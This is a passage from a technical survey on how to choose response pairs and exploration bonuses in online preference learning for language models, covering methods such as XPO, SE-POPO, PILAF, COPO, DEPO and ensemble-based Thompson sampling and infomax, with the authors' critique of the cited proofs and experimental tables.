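The theorem requires every candidate win rate to be linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. This is hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model, which the lemma uses. If the reward is linear in a few features, the win rate is a logistic function of them and generally not linear in any short list of features. Giving every pair of responses its own feature would satisfy both assumptions, but d would then be the number of possible pairs.

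Chen and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't assume linearity, which replaces d with a general measure of how long the learner's predicted win rates can keep being wrong. For Bradley-Terry rewards that are linear in known features, the standard bounds on such measures grow with the ratio between the steepest and flattest slopes of the logistic curve, which is exponential in R_max. The theorem therefore removes the exponential factor from the conversion of win rates to rewards, but the measure that replaces d could still contain it.

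The guarantee also differs slightly from XPO's because it bounds the shortfall in reward, without the KL penalty. It requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T.

### What happened when models trained on each kind of pair

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues drew both responses from the current policy instead of using the interval sampler. They ran three rounds, and the current policy replaced the reference policy after each one. They also dropped the first half of the bonus because drawing fresh responses during each update was extremely slow. The remaining term, α·σ(−r̂(y′)), lowers the probability of the second response.

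SE-POPO's bonus is close to XPO's. At the start of a round the implied reward is zero, so it pushes down the log-probability of y′ with strength αβ/4. The experiments used α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, which gives 0.0025, compared with 0.001 for the XPO runs. Both bonuses were halved in the second round and switched off in the third. The difference in benchmark scores between SE-POPO and XPO therefore mostly reflects the stronger bonus and doesn't test the effect of the improving opponent.

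A separate test does bear on the choice of opponent. Chen and colleagues trained with plain iterative DPO and changed only the source of the second response:

| Second response from | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Average reward, round 2 | Average reward, round 3 (as printed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 86.95% | 91.24% | −3.35 | −2.63 |
| Reference policy | 86.83% | 89.44% | −4.09 | −0.02 |

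The third-round rewards appear to be swapped. In the main results, ordinary iterative DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, has a third-round win rate of 91.30% and an average reward of −0.02. The accompanying discussion also describes little change in reward between rounds when the second response comes from the reference policy. If the two rewards are switched back, the average reward rose by 3.3 with both responses from the current policy and by 1.5 with one from the reference. That supports the argument about weak opponents, but the win rates differ by less than two points, and the policy trained against the reference was still improving.

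Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, made the same comparison on two prompt sets with three random seeds each. The table shows win rates against the starting model on test prompts, as scored by the reward model that also supplied the labels:

| Pair compared | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
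|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference | 70.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 71.0% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 82.1% |

On Iterative-Prompt, comparing against the reference policy helped in the second round but fell behind in the third, as one would expect if the reference policy had become too weak an opponent. On Safe-RLHF, the order was reversed, with differences of less than a point. Including the current policy in the pair clearly matters by the third round, but it is much less clear whether both responses should come from it.

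None of these runs tests Xie and colleagues' warning well, because three rounds at a moderate β may leave a language model varied enough that two of its samples still differ. The reference policy also remains a common source of the comparison response. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defends learning without deliberate exploration, but its Bradley-Terry experiments still take the second response from the reference policy.

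### Best against worst

Another option is to draw many responses from the current policy and compare two that are far apart in quality. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 method by Dong and colleagues in which a reward model scores eight responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring become the training pair.

If the rewards of a policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed, the best and worst of eight responses differ by 2.8 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two random responses. Pairing the best with the worst therefore makes it less likely that the two are near-copies. If the standard deviation is 1, the best response would beat the worst about 94% of the time, so the label would be fairly predictable but still informative. If the standard deviation is 3, the outcome would be almost certain.

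The method suits a reward model, which can easily score eight responses. A human rater would have to judge all eight to identify the two to use. Feng and colleagues therefore tested a version that picks the pair by DPO's implied reward and needs only one label. This version saves labels but selects pairs whose implied rewards already differ widely. It never selects a response to which the policy wrongly assigns an average reward, even though labeling that response could improve the policy more.

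### Sampling that offsets the logistic curve

Shi and colleagues instead study how quickly gradient descent corrects the policy's implied rewards when labels are unlimited. Their theory covers a short list of responses, each with its own logit and a reward between 0 and 1, and assumes every step uses the exact gradient of the expected loss.

For each pair, the DPO gradient is proportional to the difference between the true and implied win rates. Near the solution, this is the error in the implied reward gap multiplied by the slope of the logistic curve. Lopsided pairs have a lower slope, so gradient descent corrects them more slowly. Sampling each pair in proportion to one over the slope would cancel this effect, and the required weight has a convenient form:

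$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)}=2+e^{z}+e^{-z},\qquad z=r(y)-r(y').$$

The constant 2 corresponds to drawing both responses uniformly. The two exponentials correspond to drawing one response in proportion to e^r and the other in proportion to e^(−r). A mixture of these two kinds of pair therefore has the right weights. The true reward is unknown, but the implied reward can replace it.

With uniform sampling, the bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, to 0.588^T after T steps. With the mixture, the error after each step is proportional to the square of the error before it, and the bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bound is 0.07 with uniform sampling and about 0.0000002 with the mixture.

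This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, since it favours lopsided pairs. The results differ because of noise: an exact gradient from a lopsided pair is weak but accurate, so using the pair more often makes up for the weakness, whereas a real label on such a pair is a nearly predictable yes or no. Shi and colleagues do allow for a little noise in a second theorem. The conflict is also minor in their setting, because with rewards between 0 and 1 the mixture draws the most lopsided pair only 27% more often than an even one.

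For language models, a distribution based on the current policy replaces the uniform one. The resulting sampler reached third-round test win rates of 80.7% on Safe-RLHF and 84.4% on Iterative-Prompt. Drawing both responses from the current policy gave win rates 2.4 points lower on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 points lower on Iterative-Prompt, though the Iterative-Prompt difference was smaller than the spread between seeds.

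### PILAF

Feng and colleagues derive a similar sampler by requiring instead that a step on the DPO loss point in the direction that most improves the true objective J. The gradient of J depends on differences in reward, while the gradient of the DPO loss depends on differences in win rate. Weighting pairs by one over the slope converts differences in win rate into differences in reward, up to a second-order error.

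Their practical method, PILAF (policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback), draws both responses from the current policy half the time. Otherwise it draws one response from each of two modified policies:

$$\pi^+\propto\pi_\theta\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\beta},\qquad \pi^-\propto\pi_\theta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The first policy goes slightly further than the current policy in the direction training has already taken, and the second goes slightly back toward the reference. The method approximates both by mixing the logits of the current policy and the reference at each token, so it needs no reward model or extra tuning parameter. A pair takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate as an ordinary one, but no more work to label.

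The even split approximates the theory, in which the share of pairs from π⁺ and π⁻ is at least half and grows with the spread of the implied rewards. If those rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the share would be 73%.

PILAF doesn't seek out unfamiliar responses, so one that the policy almost never produces remains almost as hard to find. At the start of training, the current policy is the reference policy, so π⁺ and π⁻ are identical to it. In the earlier example with three responses, training had raised B from 9% to 19% and left C at 1%. At β = 0.1, π⁺ would produce B about 20% of the time and C about 1%.

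In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from the labels of a fixed reward model, with β = 0.1. The table gives average rewards and KL-regularised objectives, and higher is better for both:

| Pair compared | Reward, iterative DPO | Objective, iterative DPO | Reward, online DPO | Objective, online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | −13.68 | −4.96 | −7.11 |
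| Best and worst of eight by implied reward | −10.13 | −13.37 | −5.54 | −6.77 |
| Current against reference, with XPO's loss | −10.51 | −12.80 | −6.42 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | −12.30 | −4.88 | −6.42 |

The paper reports an objective of −8.96 for online DPO with XPO's pairing, but the value calculated from its reward and KL figures is −8.07. Either value would be the lowest in the column.

PILAF reached the best objective value in both settings. In iterative DPO, it matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training and therefore fewer labels. In online DPO, it earned almost the same reward as ordinary sampling, and most of its advantage came from staying closer to the reference policy.

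XPO's pairing had the lowest reward in both settings, as Chen and colleagues would predict, but in iterative DPO it stayed so close to the reference policy that its objective value was second best. The runs also combined the reference opponent with XPO's bonus, so they can't show which caused these results.

### Choosing from a larger pool

These methods all choose which policies supply the pair, but a more direct approach is to choose the pair itself. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) propose a sampler based on a G-optimal design, the set of measurements that minimises the largest uncertainty in any prediction. For policies that are linear in known features, apart from normalisation, they prove that the sampler reaches the target in two rounds, however poorly the starting policy covers the best responses. Applying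 it literally to a language model would require choosing among all possible responses.

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) generate a large pool of responses to each prompt from the reference policy, then pick pairs to label across all prompts at once. A pool of eight responses contains 28 possible pairs. Their criterion favours pairs that reduce the errors most damaging to the final policy, and they prove matching upper and lower bounds on the policy's shortfall. In tests on film reviews and on helpfulness and harmlessness data, their methods made better use of labels than common rules for picking pairs.

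They choose all the pairs before seeing any label, when the reward gaps that can strongly affect the best choice under the Bradley-Terry model are still unknown. The pool also can't contain a response that the reference policy never produces, but it can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to find a rare one. In the earlier example where B appears once in a thousand samples, random pairs need about 500 labels on average before one compares B with A. A pool of 1,000 samples contains at least one B 63% of the time, and a selection rule that skips identical responses would then send the comparison of A with B to the rater first.

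Finding the rare response takes a thousand generations instead of hundreds of labels, which is worthwhile when a human does the labelling. Smaller pools are much less likely to include a response this rare. *AERO* (2026) draws 20 candidates per prompt from the latest policy and uses disagreement between reward models to decide which pairs need a trusted label, but a pool of 20 would include B only 2% of the time.

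## How can past data show what the model does not yet know?

Choosing an informative pair requires a record of what has been learned from earlier labels. The bonuses in XPO, VPO and SELM are computed without such a record, so a rare response still counts as unfamiliar even after the rater has judged a thousand responses like it. A bonus computed from the labelled pairs can shrink as evidence accumulates. The standard version of this bonus comes from the theory of linear rewards.

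### The elliptical bonus

Suppose again that the reward is θ·φ(x, y), where φ lists the features of a response, and write ψ for the difference between the two responses' features in a pair. The learner adds up the products ψψᵀ over all past pairs and uses the result to measure how new another pair would be:

$$V=\lambda I+\sum_{s}\psi_s\psi_s^{\top},\qquad b(\psi)=\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi}.$$

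V is the covariance matrix of the past data, apart from scaling, and the small constant λ ensures that it has an inverse. The bonus b(ψ) is the length of ψ after each direction is shrunk, with more shrinking in directions that have more past data. Pairs with equal bonuses lie on an ellipse, hence the name.

Suppose responses have two features, their length and whether they check their arithmetic. The rater has judged 100 pairs that differ by 1 in length only, and one pair that differs by 1 in checking only. With λ = 1, V is a diagonal matrix with entries 101 and 2.

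| The new pair differs in | Bonus now | Bonus after one label on that pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Checking only | 0.707 | 0.577 |
| Both | 0.714 | 0.581 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that the bonus applies to a pair of responses rather than to a single response. If two responses both check their arithmetic and are otherwise alike, their bonus is zero, no matter how rare such responses are.

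Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the formula as a ratio between two errors. For any two candidate reward functions with weights θ₁ and θ₂,

$$\big|(\theta_1-\theta_2)\cdot\psi\big|\;\le\; b(\psi)\,\sqrt{\lambda\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2+\sum_s\big((\theta_1-\theta_2)\cdot\psi_s\big)^2}.$$

The left side is the difference between the two functions on the new pair. The square root is their difference on the past pairs, plus a small term for λ. If the square root equals 1, the two functions can differ by up to 0.71 in the value they assign to checking but by only 0.10 in the value they assign to length.

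The bonus can't stay large for long, because each label on an unfamiliar pair makes similar pairs familiar too. It can exceed a fixed threshold only a limited number of times, roughly proportional to the number of features, d. Most guarantees for these methods depend on this limit.

The matrix counts every label equally, although a label on a lopsided pair carries less information. Xiong and colleagues' proof allows for this by assuming the worst case for every label, which multiplies the number of labels by (2 + e^B + e^(−B))², where B limits the size of the weights. This factor is about 26 at B = 1 and 22,600 at B = 5.

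### A second policy that looks for gaps

Xiong and colleagues give the two responses in a pair different jobs. A main policy, π_t, is simply the best policy for the reward that fits the labels best. It doesn't explore. A second policy, which they call the enhancer, supplies the other response, and the algorithm chooses it to make the pair as uncertain as possible:

$$\max_{\pi'}\;\sum_{x}\big\|\phi(x,\pi')-\phi(x,\pi_t)\big\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

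Here φ(x, π) is the average of the features over a policy's responses, and the subscript indicates elliptical length. A string of random characters would also have unfamiliar features, so the algorithm requires that β times the KL divergence from π_t not exceed the uncertainty gained, up to a constant. The guarantee covers only the main policy's shortfall, so a bad response from the enhancer uses up a label but doesn't add to that shortfall.

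With d features, the algorithm needs about d²/ε² labels to come within ε of the best policy, ignoring logarithms and the factor for lopsided pairs. This holds however poorly the starting data cover good responses. But the labels must be collected in roughly d log d batches. With 512 features that is about 4,300 batches, while experiments in this field usually use three.

Xiong and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simpler scheme when plenty of varied labelled data already exist. In this scheme, the reference policy supplies the second response, with no search for uncertainty. The existing data must be comparable in size to the new data. The paper cites Llama 2, which combined 1.5 million existing comparisons with 1.4 million new ones.

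Because the formula uses averages, it can miss differences between individual responses. Suppose half of the enhancer's responses are longer than the main policy's and half are shorter by the same amount. The average difference is zero, so the formula assigns no uncertainty to the enhancer, even though the two responses in every pair would differ in length.

Ye and colleagues apply the same design to preferences that no reward function can describe. Their enhancer maximises a more general ratio, which is the largest disagreement any candidate preference function could have with the current estimate about the new pair of policies, divided by that function's disagreement with the estimate about past pairs. For Bradley-Terry preferences with linear rewards, this ratio is at most 1 + e^B times the elliptical length. Their main policy comes within ε of one that no competing policy can beat, after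 a number of labels that grows with the square of a measure of how long new data can remain hard to predict from past data.

Neither group ran this search on a language model. A neural network has no formula for its uncertainty, and finding the most uncertain policy would require solving a second training problem in every round. Xiong and colleagues list the usual substitutes for this search. Anthropic compared models saved at different points in training, Meta varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2, and others took the best of several samples. Disagreement among separately trained reward models can also be used to estimate uncertainty.

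Ye and colleagues used a knockout tournament to pick the best of four samples from the main policy as the enhancer's response. For a Bradley-Terry reward, this keeps the enhancer's KL divergence from the main policy below log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64, so it meets the requirement to stay close. But the tournament doesn't select for uncertainty, which is also required. If the single label on arithmetic checking went against checking, the tournament would tend to reject responses that check, while the enhancer in the theorem would favor them. Their online model won 17.67% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 9.36% for the best offline model, but some or all of that gain could come from fresh data rather than the enhancer.

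### Counting responses that never repeat

An older way to measure familiarity is to count. If a response has come up N times, its bonus is 1/√N. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, build a method called COPO on this idea. The obvious difficulty is that a long response almost never comes up twice, so COPO trains a small network to estimate a pseudo-count, roughly the number of similar responses in the data. The trick uses coin flips:

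1. A frozen language model reads the prompt and response. Its last hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, describes the pair.
2. For every response in the data, the program flips 20 coins, each giving +1 or −1.
3. A network with one layer of 32 units learns to predict the 20 coins from the hidden state, with a squared-error loss.
4. If the same hidden state appeared m times with different coins, the best prediction is the average of those coins. The square of such an average is 1/m on average, so the mean squared output estimates 1/m.

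For a response seen four times, the estimate averages 0.25 and the bonus is about 0.5. With 20 coins, the estimate is typically off by about a quarter of that average.

When no response repeats, the count depends on how well the network can distinguish hidden states. A network that fitted the data perfectly would reproduce every coin flip and give each response a count of one. A network that had barely learned would predict values near zero, the average of a fair coin, and so give every response a high count, as if it were familiar. COPO trains its network for a single pass over the data, so which responses count as similar depends partly on the learning rate. Nothing in the loss forces a low count for a response far from all the data.

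The count enters the training objective as an average over the policy's own responses:

$$\max_\pi\;-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right].$$

In the earlier example, the current policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. XPO's bonus left C's logit unchanged and made B's probability grow 2.6 times as fast as C's. Suppose the past data contain 90 A's, 9 B's and one C. With λ = 0.01, an exact gradient step on COPO's bonus changes the logits of A, B and C by (−0.042, +0.033, +0.008), and B's probability grows 1.7 times as fast as C's. Once the data contain 99 B's, the changes become (−0.006, −0.002, +0.009), and only C's logit rises. XPO's bonus can't shift from B to C in this way because it doesn't depend on how often B has appeared in the data.

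### What COPO proves and what it ran

Bai and colleagues prove that regret grows like √T for linear rewards with an elliptical bonus. They then argue that this bonus equals the count bonus when each response has its own feature. That argument holds for a matrix built from single responses, and even then only as an upper bound unless the policy always gives the same response. Preference data produce a matrix built from differences between responses. If the rater has compared A with B 100 times and neither with anything else, the count bonus for A is 0.10 at λ = 1. The elliptical bonus is 0.71, because the labels show how A compares with B but not how either compares with a third response.

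The regret proof has the same mismatch, because it adds up the bonuses of single responses but relies on a lemma about the differences used to build the matrix. When both samples are A, the difference is zero, so the matrix doesn't change and A's bonus doesn't fall. The argument for √T growth then fails, in the same situation where passive exploration fails. COPO's bound also lacks the factor exponential in 1/β that appears in VPO's bound for the same kind of sampling, which is a reason to distrust COPO's bound.

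COPO's experiments depart further from its theory. They built pairs as SELM did, from one new response per prompt and two stored ones. The policy generated the new response at temperature zero, always choosing the most likely next token, so a response like C, with a 1% chance, would never appear. Bai and colleagues warn in their introduction that a deterministic policy adds nothing to coverage. New kinds of response could enter the data only if training changed which response was most likely.

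The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| Starting model and data | Round | Online DPO | SELM | COPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, all prompts | 1 | 30.9% | 31.1% | 33.7% |
| | 3 | 33.2% | 34.7% | 35.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, all prompts | 1 | 20.5% | 20.5% | 26.4% |
| | 3 | 22.2% | 24.3% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, 20% of the data | 1 | 26.6% | 27.8% | 28.3% |
| | 3 | 28.2% | 29.3% | 31.8% |

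COPO leads throughout, but on the full data most of its lead is already there after the first round. Better exploration can't explain that early lead, because every method had trained only on responses from the same starting model. COPO also trained a small set of added weights (LoRA), while the baselines updated the whole model. Bai and colleagues regard this as a handicap, but it may have helped, because COPO still led online DPO by 2 points after the first round on Llama with a bonus ten times weaker. The test with 20% of the data is better evidence for exploration, because COPO's lead over online DPO grew from 1.7 points after the first round to 3.6 after the third.

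A response can also seem unfamiliar just because it is long. In the last round, Zephyr's responses grew longer and its adjusted win rate fell slightly, from 27.2% to 26.9%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus caused this.

### DEPO

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that earlier bonuses are averages over the current policy's responses, which a limited history of labels can't estimate well. After a few unfavourable labels, a policy may stop producing some kind of response, and nothing in the bonus reflects how few labels there were. Their method, DEPO, starts from SE-POPO's bonus, the predicted chance of beating the sampler, and adds an elliptical term inside it:

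$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')+c_t\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V_t^{-1}\psi}\,\big)\Big].$$

When c_t = 1 and the estimated rewards are equal, the optimistic win rate is 67% for a pair that differs in arithmetic checking and 52% for a pair that differs in length.

The guarantee concerns preference regret, the shortfall in win rate against the sampler. In general, its exploration cost is of order e^(O(S)) d√T, where S limits the size of the reward weights. The exponential factor comes from the flat part of the logistic curve, which SE-POPO tried to avoid. Zhang and colleagues also prove a second bound for varied data, with an exploration cost of order

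$$e^{O(S)}\sqrt d\,\Big(\sqrt{T/\gamma}+1/\gamma^2\Big),$$

where γ is the least average squared difference between paired responses in any direction of the feature space. They present this as an improvement, but it can't be one, apart from logarithmic factors. The theory limits each ψ to a length of 1, so the average squared differences add up to at most 1 over d directions, and γ is at most 1/d. Putting γ = 1/d into the first term gives d√T again.

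In the implementation, the features are averages of a frozen model's hidden states, which a fixed random projection compresses to 512 numbers. Sampling fresh responses for the bonus would be slow, so DEPO computes it on past pairs. The printed objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_s\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_s^w)-\hat r(y_s^l)\big)+\alpha\sum_s\sigma\big(\hat r(y'_s)+b_s\big),$$

where y′_s is the second response in pair s and b_s is the pair's elliptical bonus, rescaled so that its median is about 0.02.

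This change removes nearly all of the history's influence. Training can't alter b_s, so b_s matters only through the slope of the logistic curve, which sets how strongly the second term affects training. Adding 0.02 changes that slope by less than 2%. The rescaling also keeps the typical bonus at 0.02 however many labels arrive, whereas a true measure of uncertainty would shrink. The remaining term raises the probability of the second response whether or not it won. SE-POPO's implementation lowers that probability, so the sign may be a misprint, but the history would have just as little influence with the sign reversed.

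Zhang and colleagues trained two models for three rounds each. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a reward model rated the responses. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, the preferred program was the one that passed more tests. The table gives results after the third round. The reward model used in training also did the scoring for the first two columns of results. The last three columns give the share of LiveCodeBench programming problems solved on the first attempt.

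| Method | Prompts like those in training | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Easy code | Medium code | Hard code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5% | 91.2% | 36.1% | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 91.6% | 38.2% | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| SE-POPO | 73.2% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 92.8% | 41.6% | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

The gains over SE-POPO on chat are roughly one to three times the reported spreads of half a point. The gains on easy and medium code are larger. These gains are hard to attribute to the uncertainty term because it has so little effect in the printed objective.

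Two further results raise doubts. Cutting α to a tenth of its default should bring DEPO close to plain DPO, but the average reward on prompts like those in training fell to −3.89, well below plain DPO's −2.36. The paper's measurements of coverage also contradict each other. Ten directions account for 59% of the total variation in DEPO's pairs, so by the paper's formula, the effective number of directions can't exceed 29 of the 512, or 6%, but the reported figure is 81%.

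### Optimism under other penalties

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, put the uncertainty back into the reward estimate and allow penalties other than KL. An f-divergence is the reference policy's average of f(π/π_ref) for some convex function f, and KL is the case f(u) = u log u. For many choices of f, the best policy has the form

$$\pi(y|x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\;h\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

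where h is the inverse of the derivative f′ and λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. For KL, h is an exponential.

Their optimistic algorithm compares one response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. After each label, it refits the reward and adds a bonus to each response's reward, equal to the average uncertainty of comparing that response with the current policy's responses. The next policy maximizes the reward plus this bonus. In the next round, the current policy becomes the previous one, so the rater makes the comparison whose uncertainty the bonus measured. For linear rewards, the elliptical length bounds this uncertainty.

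The regret bound grows with log T instead of √T because a regularised objective is flat near its best policy, so a small error in the reward lowers the objective only in proportion to the error's square. If errors shrink like 1/√t, they sum to about 200 over 10,000 rounds, while their squares sum to about 10. But the bound also contains a factor of 1/β. At β = 0.01, this factor is 100, which outweighs the roughly 20-fold reduction over 10,000 rounds, ignoring other constants.

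Estimating the worst-case uncertainty in every round takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues propose a second scheme that skips this step. This scheme samples responses in proportion to π_ref·h′, where h′ measures how much an error in a response's reward would change its probability. Some pairs come instead from two versions of this distribution, one tilted toward high estimated rewards and the other toward low ones.

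For KL, h′ equals h, so the sampling distribution is the current policy and the scheme resembles PILAF. A penalty that adds a χ² term to KL gives sampling weights of π/(1 + 2π/π_ref). If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and training makes one ten times as likely and the other a tenth as likely, the policy produces the first 100 times as often as the second. The scheme samples it only 5.7 times as often. This helps neglected responses, but h′ doesn't record past data, since a response can keep the same weight after a thousand labels.

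Wu and colleagues prove that the second scheme's shortfall shrinks like d/T once T is large enough. The proof expands the objective around the true reward, so it doesn't show how long the learner takes to get near that reward. In simulations with ten possible responses and 25 features, the second scheme beat the optimistic one, and ordinary sampling from the best-fitting policy was competitive with both.

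### What each method has to keep and compute

| Method | Kept between rounds | Extra computation | Difference between the proof and the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancer policy | Covariance matrix, or all past pairs | Search for the most uncertain policy | Best-of-n or another heuristic replaced the search |
| COPO | Counting network with about 130,000 weights | Training that network each round | Learned counts replaced the elliptical bonus, on temperature-zero responses |
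| DEPO | 512 × 512 matrix | One matrix update per pair | The bonus covers only past pairs, with a rescaled width |
| Optimism with f-divergences | All past pairs | Worst-case uncertainty of each response | The simulation measured uncertainty against the reference policy's average features |
| Sampling by h′ | All past pairs | Sampling from three reweighted policies | Run as designed, but only with ten responses |

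DEPO's matrix takes up only about 2 megabytes, and updating it takes very little compute compared with generating a response. The computationally demanding part is finding responses with a high bonus. None of the language-model experiments included this search; they either used responses chosen on other grounds or computed the bonus on existing responses. The same matrix could instead be used to score every pair in a pool of candidates before any of them reaches the rater, without a search over policies or an extra term in the loss.

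## How many labels does choosing the most uncertain pair save?

An algorithm can score every possible pair in a pool of responses and send the rater only the pair the reward model is least sure about. In the largest test of this method, Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. Some of that saving comes from updating the model online. Studies that tested the choice of pairs more directly have reported anything from a tenfold saving to none.

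### Double Thompson sampling with a fixed language model

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, an exploration rule picked two, and a simulated rater chose between them. To measure progress, they had Nano write 100 responses to each new prompt and took the one the reward model scored highest. The win rate was how often the simulated rater preferred this response to an ordinary one from Nano.

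When an ordinary reward model predicts a 50% chance that the first response wins, the two responses may be equally good, or the model may not have learned enough to predict which is better. The probability alone doesn't distinguish these cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) nevertheless uses it as the measure of uncertainty when deciding which pairs to label.

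An epistemic neural network separates the two cases. It takes an extra input, and each value of that input gives a different plausible reward function. Dwaracherla and colleagues used the simplest version, an ensemble of ten small networks, or heads, that take the language model's internal representation of a response as input. The heads start from different random weights, and training penalises each head for moving away from its initial weights. Their reward estimates converge for responses similar to those already labelled but continue to differ for others.

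Scoring predictions on single labels can't show whether this disagreement is meaningful. Suppose one head gives the first response a 10% chance of winning and another gives it 90%. The average is 50%, the same as a coin flip. But if one of the heads is right, two labels on the same pair will agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin flips. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore also scored joint predictions of several labels. The ensemble did much better than an ordinary reward model on these, though the two were about equal on single labels.

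They compared two rules that use the ensemble. Double Thompson sampling draws a head at random and takes the response that head scores highest, then keeps drawing heads until one scores a different response highest. After 30 failures, it picks the second response at random. Infomax picks the pair whose predicted win probability varies most between heads. It may use labels to work out exactly how bad a poor response is, while double Thompson sampling rarely selects a response that no head ranks first.

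Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. With about 3,000 labels, double Thompson sampling reached the win rate that random pairs reached with 30,000. All the win rates eventually levelled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the reward model. When a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in win rate corresponds to a large difference in the number of labels, so a tenfold saving does not imply a much better model.

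### The variance rule

Asghari and colleagues returned to infomax, this time with a language model that learns. They started from a fine-tuned Gemma model with nine billion parameters and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. The simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. Each batch of labels involves five steps:

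1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, drawing every token from the five it considers most likely.
2. For each prompt, 100 heads predict the winner of all 120 possible pairs. The pair with the largest variance across heads goes to the rater.
3. The 64 labels update the main reward model, including the large network that the heads share. They then update each head separately, with the shared network frozen.
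4. The policy takes a gradient step on the labelled pairs and on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each prompt.
5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts and takes another step, using only the main reward model's scores.

The uncertainty estimates affect only step 2. Each head adds the outputs of two networks, a fixed random one and a trained one. The trained network can offset the random one on responses similar to labeled ones, but on other responses the random networks keep the heads' outputs different.

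A small example with three heads and two pairs shows what the rule selects. The middle columns give each head's predicted chance that the first response wins:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Average | Expected rater noise | Variance across heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 45% | 50% | 55% | 50% | 0.248 | 0.002 |
| Pair 2 | 55% | 80% | 95% | 77% | 0.152 | 0.027 |

The last two columns add up to the total variance of the label. Writing p_z for head z's prediction and p̄ for the average,

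$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[p_z(1-p_z)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_z(p_z).$$

Pair 1's label is less predictable, but nearly all of that unpredictability is rater noise, which more labels can't remove. The variance rule picks pair 2. If we trusted the three heads equally at first, seeing the second response win pair 2 would shift our weights on them to 64%, 29% and 7%, while the same outcome for pair 1 would shift them only to 37%, 33% and 30%.

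The rule skips pairs of nearly identical responses, because every head predicts about 50% for them. It also skips pairs with a large estimated reward gap, even if the heads' estimates differ. If three heads estimate the gap at 4, 6 and 8, their predicted probabilities have a variance of only 0.00006. When the estimates are close together, this variance is roughly the variance of the estimated gap multiplied by the squared slope of the logistic curve. For linear rewards, the variance of the gap corresponds to the square of the elliptical bonus.

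Before any labels arrive, the heads are random, and their disagreement mostly reflects how differently the language model represents the two responses. The rule therefore mainly selects responses that differ from each other. Asghari and colleagues give an example from this stage in which the prompt asks whether a remark about water in vegetables is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair, which the rule picks, was "positive" and "Neutral."

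### The affirmative nudge

The policy does not learn by DPO. For a response Y paired with Y′, Asghari and colleagues use the gradient

$$\Big(p(Y\succ Y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y|X)$$

plus a term that holds the policy near a moving average of its own recent parameters. Here p is the main reward model's prediction. Because the average moves, this term limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually go from the starting model.

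They call the small positive number ε an affirmative nudge. Without it, the win rate of their online training rose and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse final results.

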